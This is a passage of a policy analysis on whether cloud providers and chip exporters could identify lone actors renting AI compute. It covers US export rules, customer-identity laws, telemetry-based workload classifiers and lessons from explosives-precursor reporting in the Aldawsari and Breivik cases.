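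The Commerce Department has since regulated cloud rental differently, through a rule aimed at Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew to meet the demand. The new rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, although the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

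An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

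In hardware, the threshold is about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

At 15,824 TPP per chip, it takes 759 chips to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review uses 15,832 TPP per chip, which lowers the number to 758. The small difference could come from rounding in the chip's published speeds. Either number requires 95 servers with eight chips each, which would cost about $3,400 an hour at Nebius's price. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over five months.

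An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the department counts "linked data centers" together. These are data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. The department also adds together the use of all the companies covered by the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If 95 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented one eight-chip server in the same data centre, they would together exceed the threshold. An operator near the limit therefore has to find out who owns even its smaller customers.

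The law reaches these customers through the companies that supply the chips. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter should have records of the data centre's KYC checks. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. A chip seller in California may therefore have to understand who a Malaysian data centre's customers are.

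If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the department will presume the exporter knew of the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. An exporter that accepts silence therefore risks a violation, which weakens the incentive to do only the minimum.

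The duty continues after delivery. National Law Review (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre later starts serving covered companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt if someone reports the arrangement to the department.

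These checks would reveal very little about an individual renter. One H100 is 0.13% of the threshold, and the records cover a customer's ownership and nationality, not plans for violence. An Australian who rented a single chip in Malaysia might have to state that no one in China controlled the account. The data centre could then show the exporter that it had checked, but neither would have reason to send the person's name to the US government. If the police later had a suspect, the data centre's file might confirm the rental.

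The rule does not cover an American who rents chips in a US data centre because, as the National Law Review points out, it does not apply to chips that have not left the country. The rule may also change or be challenged in court. WilmerHale notes that the department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill.

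### Laws that include domestic customers

California came close to requiring checks on Americans as well. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, with a section on companies that operate computing clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, the same size as in Biden's order. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models.

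Unlike the federal proposal, which covered only foreign customers, these checks applied to customers from anywhere. The amount of computing power required to trigger them still excluded small actors. A model generally came under the bill only if its initial training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection applies directly to lone actors, but addressing it would require checking many more customers. California's later AI law places no equivalent duty on cluster operators.

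India already requires identity checks on cloud customers for rentals of any size. Since 2022, its national computer security agency, CERT-In, has required cloud companies, data centres and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks to keep customers' verified names, addresses and telephone numbers. The records must also include the customer's ownership, the purpose of the rental and the internet addresses used, and companies must keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves. China requires people to register for many internet services under their real names, and its large cloud companies verify customers before renting them servers in mainland China.

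The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires Chinese recipients of certain American chips to run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. This requirement supports American export policy and has little to do with violent individuals.

The table compares these rules for a private person who has no links to a country under embargo.

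| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Which customers it covers | A local resident renting eight H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Not adopted | Those near or above GPT-4's training compute | No thorough check |
| US proposal of January 2024 | Apparently not final | Mainly foreign customers of US clouds | An American might have to state who owns the account |
| US rule of November 2026 | In force | Customers of foreign data centres, for ties to listed countries | Does not apply to data centres in the US |
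| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Those using enough compute to train a covered model | No check |
| India's directions of 2022 | In force | Customers of any size | Verified name and stated purpose on file |

Of the rules in the table, only India's would put a domestic small actor's verified name on file. This gives an investigator a useful starting point, but it does not help the cloud company decide which of its many customers to report.

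### What cloud companies ask for today

The United States has no general legal requirement for cloud providers to check customers' identities, so providers decide what to ask. The largest providers usually ask for a name, postal address, phone number and payment card, and they confirm the phone number and card automatically. Many also limit what a new account can rent. A customer who wants AI chips may have to request a higher limit and explain why, and an employee sometimes reviews the request.

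Providers introduced these controls mainly to avoid unpaid bills and stolen cards. They can still help an investigator, because a card normally leads to a bank that has verified its customer. The cloud company has then, in effect, relied on the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) check. A prepaid card or cryptocurrency payment may offer no such link.

Large orders get more attention from providers. Egan and Heim expected rentals worth tens of millions of dollars to involve negotiations with a sales team, which would want to know who would pay. Much smaller clusters often involve a sales team too, because the provider has to reserve the machines. A month on eight H100s falls between a casual rental and a negotiated contract, so the customer might talk to a salesperson at one company and just enter a card number at another.

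Small rental marketplaces tend to ask customers for less identification than large clouds do. Some let private owners rent out spare gaming cards by the hour, and many let anyone open an account with an email address and some prepaid credit. They compete on price and speed, and their customers include students and hobbyists who want a chip for an evening. A marketplace may know even less than a large cloud about what its customers are doing, because the machines belong to someone else.

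These differences matter more for small jobs than for large ones, because few suppliers can provide 10,000 linked chips, while almost any can rent out one chip for an hour. A customer with a small job can therefore avoid the strictest provider's checks by using another provider.

### False names, resellers and foreign providers

A lone actor can try to hide their name by using somebody else's identity. If that person knows about it, they become an accomplice or at least a witness, who may notice something odd or talk to the police. A stolen identity avoids this risk, but its owner may see an unexpected charge. Taking over an existing cloud account bypasses the sign-up check.

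Online identity checks are also becoming harder to run well. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated images and altered documents to open accounts. A cloud company that verified customers from similar images would face the same problem, probably with fewer specialists. Better fraud detection would help, but stricter checks will also reject some honest people with worn documents or poor cameras.

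A small group can also hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new requirement for companies to tell the Treasury who owned them would make this harder. The requirement began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud company would therefore have to rely more on what the customer told it or pay for its own investigation, and the expense of an investigation is hard to justify for a small rental.

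Resellers create a gap in identity checks even when everyone gives accurate information. A reseller can rent hundreds of chips under its own verified name and divide them among customers the cloud provider never meets, so the provider's KYC records identify the reseller rather than the customers using the chips. The January 2024 proposal addressed this by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. That becomes harder to enforce when one reseller supplies another, because the company that owns the machines may not know how many resellers are involved.

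The remaining way to avoid identity checks is to rent in a country with weaker rules. Allison and Triolo estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two thirds of the $180 billion world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024. An American rule would therefore affect a large part of the market, but the other third is far more than any small actor needs. Egan and Heim warned that strict rules in one country could drive customers who value privacy to less regulated countries. When India's directions came into force, several foreign VPN providers removed their servers from the country rather than comply.

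Egan and Heim proposed closing the gap with international standards modelled on those of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It also names countries that fail to apply them, so that banks elsewhere take extra care with customers from those countries. Governments could do something similar for compute and use access to American chips as leverage. This is promising for data centres that need thousands of new chips, but less so for a small company that already owns a few old ones.

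International cooperation on identity checks might be difficult. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. Governments might object less if companies reported to their own national authorities, which could then share selected information under an agreement. But an investigator tracing a lone actor would have to wait for that exchange, and a warning passed through two governments might arrive after a short rental of computing power had ended.

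### Who would pay for wider checks

Extending KYC from the largest customers to everyone would make it far more expensive. Egan and Heim expected a low burden because their scheme affected few customers, all of them able to pay. Banks, which check nearly everyone, spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 complying with financial-crime rules. Checking every cloud account could also become expensive, though cloud companies would spend much less than banks because that figure covers much more than identity checks and banks have far more customers.

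Identity checks would add the most, proportionally, to the cost of small purchases. If an automated check cost $2, it would add less than 0.01% to the price of a $26,000 rental but 40% to the price of a $5 fine-tuning job. On a gaming card that rents for 30 cents an hour, the provider would need nearly seven hours of income to recover the $2. One check could cover many rentals by the same customer, so the cost per rental would be lower for regular users than for occasional users, who are more common on small marketplaces.

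Identity checks would also reject some honest customers by mistake. In a hypothetical case, if a provider with a million honest customers rejected 2% of them, 20,000 people would need a manual review or would lose access. Workers in poor countries who have unfamiliar documents are more likely to be wrongly rejected than employees of large companies. Some people also have good reasons to avoid giving their names, such as dissidents who run services that their government wants to close.

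Storing identity documents creates a risk that they will be stolen. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents through a firm that helped with its customer support. Discord had used the photographs to settle disputes about users' ages. Requiring hundreds of cloud companies to keep such documents for years would create many similar targets. Providers could reduce the risk by keeping only proof that a check took place, but investigators would then have less information.

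Enforcement also costs money. According to Egan and Heim, regulators failed to enforce US bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did customers' efforts to evade it. FinCEN's budget for 2024 was $229 million. A regulator for cloud companies would supervise fewer large firms than FinCEN does, but the small marketplaces, where a lone actor can most easily rent a chip, would be the hardest to inspect.

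A light identity check on anyone who rents a data-centre chip seems easier to justify than a full check on every cloud account. It would leave out people who only rent storage or run a website, and would help the police trace a crime to a customer. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the check should also cover gaming cards. If it didn't, a customer could still rent an RTX 4090 anonymously and run Qwen 3.8 27B on it. If it did, a student who rents out a home computer overnight would have to make sure somebody had checked the renter's identity.

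## What a cloud provider can learn from use

Sign-up checks give a cloud company a customer's name. Once the rental starts, the company also records how the customer uses the chips, because it has to bill the customer and keep its machines working. If it could recognise a dangerous job from those records, it might catch a lone actor who had passed the sign-up checks.

### What the records contain

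*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers already collect, based on the providers' privacy policies, public data and interviews with six companies. The table applies the paper's five categories to a customer who rents eight H100s for a week to fine-tune an open-weight model with about 27 billion parameters.

| Kind of data | Do providers collect it? | What it would show about the week's job |
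|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Yes | Name, payment card, internet address, times of access |
| Billing | Yes | Eight H100s for 168 hours, about $6,000 at Nebius's price |
| Power and network traffic | Usually | Up to 10 kilowatts, a download of about 56 gigabytes, then little traffic |
| Activity inside each chip | Some do | Chips busy most of the time, memory largely full |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer is teaching the model |

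Only the last row concerns the content of the work. Providers don't look at that content without the customer's permission unless they need to do so to keep the cluster running or the law requires it.

How much a provider can see of what happens inside the chips depends on the type of rental. Many customers rent a virtual machine, which runs under the provider's controlling software. A "bare-metal" customer gets the whole computer and is responsible for all the software on it, so the provider may see little more than network traffic, power use and billing records. By contrast, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) describes Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer whose operators can get a continuous record from the graphics chips for every job.

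### Working out the amount and type of computing

Heim and colleagues propose two main uses for these records. The first is compute accounting, which means estimating how many operations a customer has run. A provider can do this from the bill alone by assuming a typical utilisation, which gives about 1.9×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the week on eight H100s. If the provider measures how busy the chips were, it doesn't need that assumption.

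Either figure is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have run many small jobs instead of one large one.

The second use, workload classification, sorts jobs by type, such as training or inference. Large-scale training keeps the chips evenly busy, with regular patterns of data exchange between them and little contact with the internet. Inference responds to user requests, so it tends to be less regular.

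Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the machines it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. The provider would run known jobs on those machines, record the measurements, and use them to write rules or train a classifier. It would then verify the identity of anyone who rented such a machine, ask what the machine was for, and check the answer against the classifier's result. Staff would follow up the doubtful cases.

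Eight H100s would not be on the list, because the proposal deliberately excludes the great majority of smaller jobs. But there is no technical reason to exclude them, and researchers have since tested classifiers on single chips.

### How accurate the classifiers are

The early evidence came from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers about a minute of chip measurements per job, from a collection of 3,430 jobs covering 26 model designs. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was trained on data from this machine and was 95% accurate across ten designs. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The MIT researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so real customers' work would probably be more varied and harder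 to classify.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect AI training. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The hardware ranged from a laptop to the newest data-centre chips. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and it mislabelled 3.06% of the non-training samples as training. It counted fine-tuning as training, not as a separate category.

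A chip's power draw alone can be enough to show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 open-weight models, each running normally (inference) and under three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters, which does not happen during inference.

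A provider could also ask customers what they are running and check whether their chips are doing something else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 chip. The detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of samples taken while the chip was generating text as declared, and 0.1% of those taken while it was idle. When it ran continuously and raised an alarm only after several suspicious samples, it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if that rate held for every chip, a provider with 1,000 chips would get about 2,700 false alarms a day.

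A power meter on the whole building would be cheaper to install than a probe on every chip, but much less useful for finding small customers. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a detector found at least 96% of large, undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each fine-tuning job drew only about 1% of the peak power, and the researchers treated these jobs as background. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

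All of these results come from experiments or simulations in which the researchers chose the mix of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models do more computing while they answer.

### Why harmless and dangerous training look the same

Even a perfect classifier would show only that the customer with eight chips had spent the week training a model. It would give the same result for a company training a chatbot on its returns policy. If a provider hosted 10,000 such jobs and one was dangerous, the classifier would label all 10,000 as training, which would not help the provider find the dangerous one.

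During training, software turns text into numbers, which the chips combine with the model's parameters. The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the model, the length of the text and settings such as how many passages the chips process at once. A passage about growing tomatoes takes as many operations as an equally long passage about growing a pathogen. In a week, eight H100s could train a 27-billion-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens of either. Two customers who trained on these different subjects with the same settings would also have matching hours, memory use, network traffic and bills. Different settings would leave different traces, but people choose settings to suit their budget and model, so a provider could infer little about their intentions from those traces.

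To tell the two jobs apart, someone would need access to the customer's files. The name of the downloaded model might show whether it was a general chatbot or a specialised biological model. The training data would show what subject the model was being trained on. An inspector could also test the finished model to find out whether it had learned something dangerous.

None of this would prove what the customer meant to do. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker might train the same model on the same papers about a virus. Unless the files contained something as explicit as a written plan, the inspector would need information about the person, which is hard for a cloud company to collect.

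The difficulty is similar when a customer rents chips to run a finished model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists as an unsolved question whether providers can use their data to recognise inference that involves malicious hacking. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that very heavy use could in principle reveal someone searching software for weaknesses, but doubts that the use will be unusual enough to stand out. That doubt seems justified, since the median successful run in AISI's hacking test cost only $168.

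### When the provider cannot read the data

Inspection is even harder if the customer uses confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on them. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before using them, and anyone with full control of the machine could then read them. Confidential computing uses a sealed-off part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that the provider's own software cannot read. The H100 has this feature, and cloud companies increasingly offer it. A hospital can use it to analyse patients' records on a rented machine without trusting the machine's owner.

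The provider can still see how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips use. But it might have no readable copy of the training data to examine or to hand over if a court ordered it to.

Supporters of the technology argue that it could also let an outsider verify that a genuine chip ran a specific program. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. If the program tests a model for dangerous knowledge, for example, the customer can prove the result without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues say a customer might also be able to prove that a training run did or did not use a particular dataset. In 2024, they noted that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

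*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checks on a job's properties that would not require direct access to its code or data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor that would produce verifiable "receipts" of which data a chip had processed and how. Ideally, the device would turn the receipts into a simple answer to an inspector's question. If that were impossible, the inspector might have to study the detailed records in a controlled room, under the customer's supervision, and leave with only what they could remember.

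*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the operator of a cluster declare whether each job is training or inference, and where in memory the model and data will be. The system would check the declaration and issue a certificate. Inspectors would also need a way to find large jobs without a certificate.

These methods can prove the answer to a precisely defined question, such as whether a job used a certain file, but they can't prove whether the customer is planning an attack. A provider could require proof that all training data came from an approved list, but researchers and businesses usually fine-tune models because they have their own data. Someone would have to read and approve each new dataset, so the provider would still be inspecting its customers' work.

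### Stolen accounts

Usage records are more helpful when someone takes over another customer's account. The name on file is the victim's, so the provider has to detect the takeover from unusual activity or a jump in the bill. It can compare current use with the account's history, which is much easier than judging whether a stranger's work is dangerous. If a small online shop that has never used a graphics chip suddenly rents forty, a call to the customer is justified. The victim also has a strong reason to complain.

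One provider's concern about unusual activity led to the arrest of a suspected lone offender in Ukraine. Police believe that the 29-year-old man ran a scheme that involved more than 1,500 accounts and mined about $2 million in cryptocurrency, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. Cyber Daily's *Prolific cryptojacker who made more than US$2m arrested in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the provider had discovered several hijacked accounts with worrying levels of activity on each. The provider went to Europol in January 2023, and police made the arrest a year later. By the time the provider approached Europol, the scheme had been running since 2021, and someone who needed a stolen account for only a week of fine-tuning would have finished long before then.

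Security companies publish figures on how thieves get into cloud accounts, but these figures don't show how many accounts thieves control at any one time. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), weak or missing credentials accounted for 27.2% of observed break-ins to Google Cloud customers' systems in the second half of 2025, down from 47.1% in the first half. Google's investigators also handled incidents on other companies' clouds and online services, and in 83% of those the attackers got in through identity problems such as stolen passwords. Most of the attackers wanted data. They hijacked cloud services to support further attacks, for example by sending fraudulent messages, in only 5% of incidents. Business Standard reported in August 2026 that the security firm CrowdStrike had found a 171% rise in crime aimed at the cloud over its latest reporting period.

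*The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, published in 2024 by the cloud security company Sysdig, estimated that a thief who used a stolen account to run hosted AI models could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day, and possibly two or three times as much with newer models. This is closer to a worst case than an average. Renting eight H100s at Nebius's price would add about $860 a day, which a small business would surely notice on its next bill, though perhaps only after the job had ended. A $5 charge to a large company's account would probably go unnoticed.

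### Routine monitoring and lawful research

One argument for routine monitoring is that most of the records already exist, so keeping them for longer would cost little. Alerts for sudden changes in use also protect customers from thieves. After a crime, a provider with a good classifier may be able to use the logs to tell the police whether a suspect had trained a model.

The main objection is that a provider looking for dangerous projects would have to inspect a great deal of lawful research. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) breaks down ten days of work on a university's GPU cluster, where 150 people submitted 7,399 jobs. Chemists reserved 38.2% of the chip time, and chemical and biological engineers another 22.7%. These two groups and the genomics department submitted 5,140 of the jobs, or more than 500 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about eleven reviewers working eight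 hours every day. The reviewers would need enough scientific training to understand the projects, and they would see unpublished results. Commercial clouds have a different mix of customers, and many more of them.

Software could do some of the reading. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers automated, privacy-protecting checks on selected customers, but questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Selecting customers also requires some reason to suspect them, and the usage records of a small job rarely provide one.

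The objection is convincing against routine inspection of customers' files, regardless of any limits in privacy law. It is weaker against recording chips and hours, which providers need to do for billing anyway. A reasonable compromise would be to keep those records for a fixed period, investigate sudden changes in an account, and open a customer's files only for a specific reason.

Providers and governments would probably still disagree about how sensitive the alerts should be. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss less, and a cloud company to set its classifier to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Every false alarm takes up the company's staff time and may drive away a customer, while most of the harm from a missed attack would fall on other people.

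## Evidence from the sale of bomb-making chemicals

No government has asked chip sellers or cloud companies to look for lone actors, so nobody knows how well they would do it. The closest real test comes from the sale of explosives precursors, the chemicals used to make home-made bombs. Shops sell some of them for cleaning, gardening and bleaching hair, and for more than a decade governments have asked sellers to report suspicious customers.

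In the winter of 2010–11, two men, each planning an attack alone, bought bomb-making chemicals, one in Texas and the other in Norway. Two companies reported the man in Texas, and the FBI arrested him within weeks. Norway's security service received the other man's name on a customs list but did not look him up, and he went on to kill 77 people.

### The rules in the European Union

Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which replaced a weaker law in February 2021, divides precursors into two lists. Members of the public may not buy or possess chemicals on the first list above set concentrations, such as 12% for hydrogen peroxide, which still allows ordinary hair bleach. The second list covers products too widely used for a limit to be practical, including some solvents and fertilisers. Anyone can buy these, but sellers must report suspicious transactions in chemicals on either list.

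Countries can make exceptions by licensing private buyers who have a good reason. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), 17 of 28 European countries had a ban and eight, including Ireland and Sweden, had a licensing system. A business that buys a restricted chemical must give proof of identity, its trade and the intended use, and the seller keeps the record for 18 months.

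The Regulation also lists signs of a suspicious purchase. A customer may be vague about the purpose, know little about the product, refuse to show identification or insist on an unusual way of paying. The quantity, concentration or combination of products may also be unusual for the stated use. The combination is often the most informative sign, because each product may have an innocent use that doesn't explain why the customer is buying the others.

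A seller may refuse a suspicious order but must report it within 24 hours, even if the customer abandons it. According to the European Parliament, the duty also applies to online marketplaces, and every country must have a contact point that is open at all hours. The type of organisation varies. Latvia's contact point is its security service, Austria's is part of a criminal intelligence office that deals with drugs, and the Netherlands lists its tax department together with the national police.

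There is some evidence that such rules change the market, but much less that they stop attacks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) found that under the previous law fewer precursors were on public sale and reports of suspicious transactions had increased, yet bomb-makers continued to obtain them. For example, the man who bombed a London Underground train at Parsons Green in 2017 bought one of his chemicals on Amazon with a £20 voucher. The increase in reports could mean that sellers had become better at noticing suspicious customers, or only that they had become more nervous.

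The European Commission adopted a programme in 2020 to collect data on the newer Regulation, and from March to June 2025 it held a public consultation for an evaluation of the law. Its public page on the law gives no count of reports, arrests or foiled plots. Without such figures, nobody outside the authorities can work out how often a report uncovers a real plot, or how many plotters bought what they needed without being reported.

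### The FBI's voluntary programme

In the United States, reporting is mostly voluntary. Under a programme called Tripwire, FBI agents visit businesses whose products could help an attacker, explain what suspicious orders look like and leave a number to call. In 2022 the FBI and CISA, the federal agency for infrastructure security, added a campaign called Operation Flashpoint for the roughly 250,000 businesses that sell, use or distribute materials that could be used to make bombs.

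A voluntary programme depends on goodwill, since a shop assistant who fails to report a suspicious customer breaks no rule. Under a legal duty, however, sellers may report weak suspicions just to avoid a fine. The FBI apparently publishes no regular figures on how many reports it receives or what comes of them, so it is impossible to say which approach works better. The public evidence is mainly individual successes, and the case of Khalid Aldawsari is one of the clearest.

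### A $435 order in Texas

Aldawsari was a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas. In December 2010 he bought two concentrated acids without difficulty. He then ordered about $435 worth of phenol, a toxic chemical that has many legitimate uses but can be used to make explosives.

He asked the supplier to send the phenol to a freight company, which would hold it for him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Convicted on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* (2012), the freight company told him it had returned the order, and it called the police. The supplier separately reported him to the FBI on 1 February 2011. When the supplier asked questions, he falsely claimed a connection to a university and said he wanted the phenol for "off-campus, personal research". The questions frustrated him, so he cancelled the order and tried another company.

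Orr, in *Texas bomb plot* for CBS News, reported no sign that the authorities had known of Aldawsari's plans before the two companies contacted them. Aldawsari had given his real name and telephone numbers, so the FBI could find him quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* reports that agents then monitored his e-mail and searched his flat twice. They found the acids, laboratory glassware, wiring, a protective suit and a journal suggesting he had been planning an attack for years. He had also sent himself lists of possible targets, including dams, nuclear power plants and the Dallas address of former President George W. Bush.

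The FBI arrested him on 23 February, 22 days after the supplier's report. In June 2012, a jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012), the local US attorney, Sarah Saldaña, said he "may well have gone undetected" without the private citizens who reported him. The timeline supports her statement, though prosecutors often thank the public. Sellers caught a lone actor whom group-based intelligence had apparently missed.

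The buyer was a private person ordering a concentrated chemical that suppliers normally sell to laboratories and schools. He wanted it delivered to a freight depot, when a laboratory would have used its own address. His claim to be a university researcher made the order more suspicious, because a real researcher would normally order through the university and have the chemical delivered to the campus. The size of the order can't have raised suspicion, since no reporting threshold based on value would be as low as $435.

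Even so, he bought the acids without trouble, and the prosecutors' accounts mention no report about the protective suit, glassware or clocks he ordered. One of the several purchases his plan required was enough to expose him. His order to a second company shows that a refusal alone would not have stopped him.

A similar order for computing power would have attracted no attention. At Nebius's price, $435 pays for about four days on one H100. Personal research, if the student gave that as the purpose, is one of the most common reasons for renting a chip, and there would be no delivery address to question.

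### A 121-kroner payment in Norway

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then shot people at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. The report of the independent 22 July Commission, *Rapport fra 22. juli-kommisjonen* (2012), found that the only trace he left beforehand came from buying equipment for the attack, so he would have left none if he had bought nothing unusual.

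The trace came to light through Global Shield, an international project to track 14 chemicals that bomb-makers seek. The World Customs Organization led the project with Interpol and the UN drugs office, and its trial phase ran from November 2010 to April 2011. An adviser at Norway's customs directorate had little time to spend on the project and realised that the fertiliser company Yara traded so much that its shipments would overwhelm any search. He therefore looked only at imports by private people, which he expected to be easier to sort and more suspicious.

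He found that a Norwegian had imported one of the watched chemicals from an online seller in Poland. The seller's website had a Norwegian version, and people discussed it on a forum for fireworks enthusiasts. The adviser then searched Norway's register of foreign payments and found 63 payments to the same seller in 2010. Breivik's payment was the smallest, at 121.22 kroner, or about $20.

On 3 December 2010, customs sent the security service, PST, a list of 41 names that included Breivik's, according to both PST's internal review, *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), and the 22 July Commission. Other accounts give different dates and numbers. Some of the confusion may come from other lists that customs sent, one with eight names in October 2010 and one with more than 20 in February 2011, neither of which included Breivik. Repeating the December search would have produced 62 names by late April and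 76 by the day of the attack.

Other agencies shared the adviser's concern. The postal service had noticed an increase in low-value parcels of chemicals from Poland and suspected that some could be for explosives. On 6 December the civil protection directorate told customs that private individuals could legally own the chemicals, but that the police should know about the parcels. The adviser forwarded this exchange to PST the same day.

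A PST officer had already searched for the one confirmed importer and found nothing, but nobody searched for the 41 people on the list. The officer passed the messages to the section for weapons of mass destruction, which declined them because it dealt with exports of chemicals and these were imports. Managers then discussed whether legal chemicals deserved attention and which section should deal with them. A weapons specialist wanted the case but needed a manager's approval, which came on 28 April 2011, almost five months after the tip. By then the specialist was about to begin ten weeks of leave and holiday, and the documents were still unprocessed when the bomb exploded.

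### Would a check have found him?

PST concluded that a prompt check would have made no difference. In its review, it reconstructed what an officer could have found by searching for all 41 people. By April 2011, 22 of them appeared in police records. Thirteen owned guns legally, and thirteen had convictions, fines or unresolved cases. Three had some recorded connection with explosives, including a 15-year-old who had detonated a small charge.

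Breivik was not one of the three. The police had fined him for graffiti in 1996, he had been convicted of riding a moped after drinking, and he had permits for two rifles. He had made 100 foreign payments, compared with an average of just over 70 for everyone on the list. An officer picking out the most worrying people on the list would have chosen others first.

The 22 July Commission accepted most of these facts but thought PST had imagined too narrow a search. An officer who treated the messages as a tip about the seller and also checked customs and postal records could have found that Breivik had bought body armour, a helmet with a visor and a part for a gun. Several of the warning signs supplied with Global Shield fitted him: he had recently founded a company that imported chemicals, he had deliveries sent to his home, and he lived in a city flat although the company was supposedly a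 farming business.

His later purchases would have made his intentions clearer. After 22 December he paid more than 15,000 kroner to another Polish company for a chemical on the Global Shield list. PST points out that the payment register did not show what he had bought and that the chemical never appeared in Norwegian customs records. Only an enquiry to the Polish authorities would have revealed what he had bought. He also acquired a pistol, moved to a farm and bought fertiliser in May 2011.

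News in English's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011) described a confidential US customs report suggesting that better coordination between Norway's police and customs might have stopped the attacks. The 22 July Commission's inquiry was more cautious. In its *Introduction with conclusions*, the commission found that PST "could have become aware of the perpetrator" with better methods and a broader focus, but saw no grounds for saying that the service could and should have averted the attacks.

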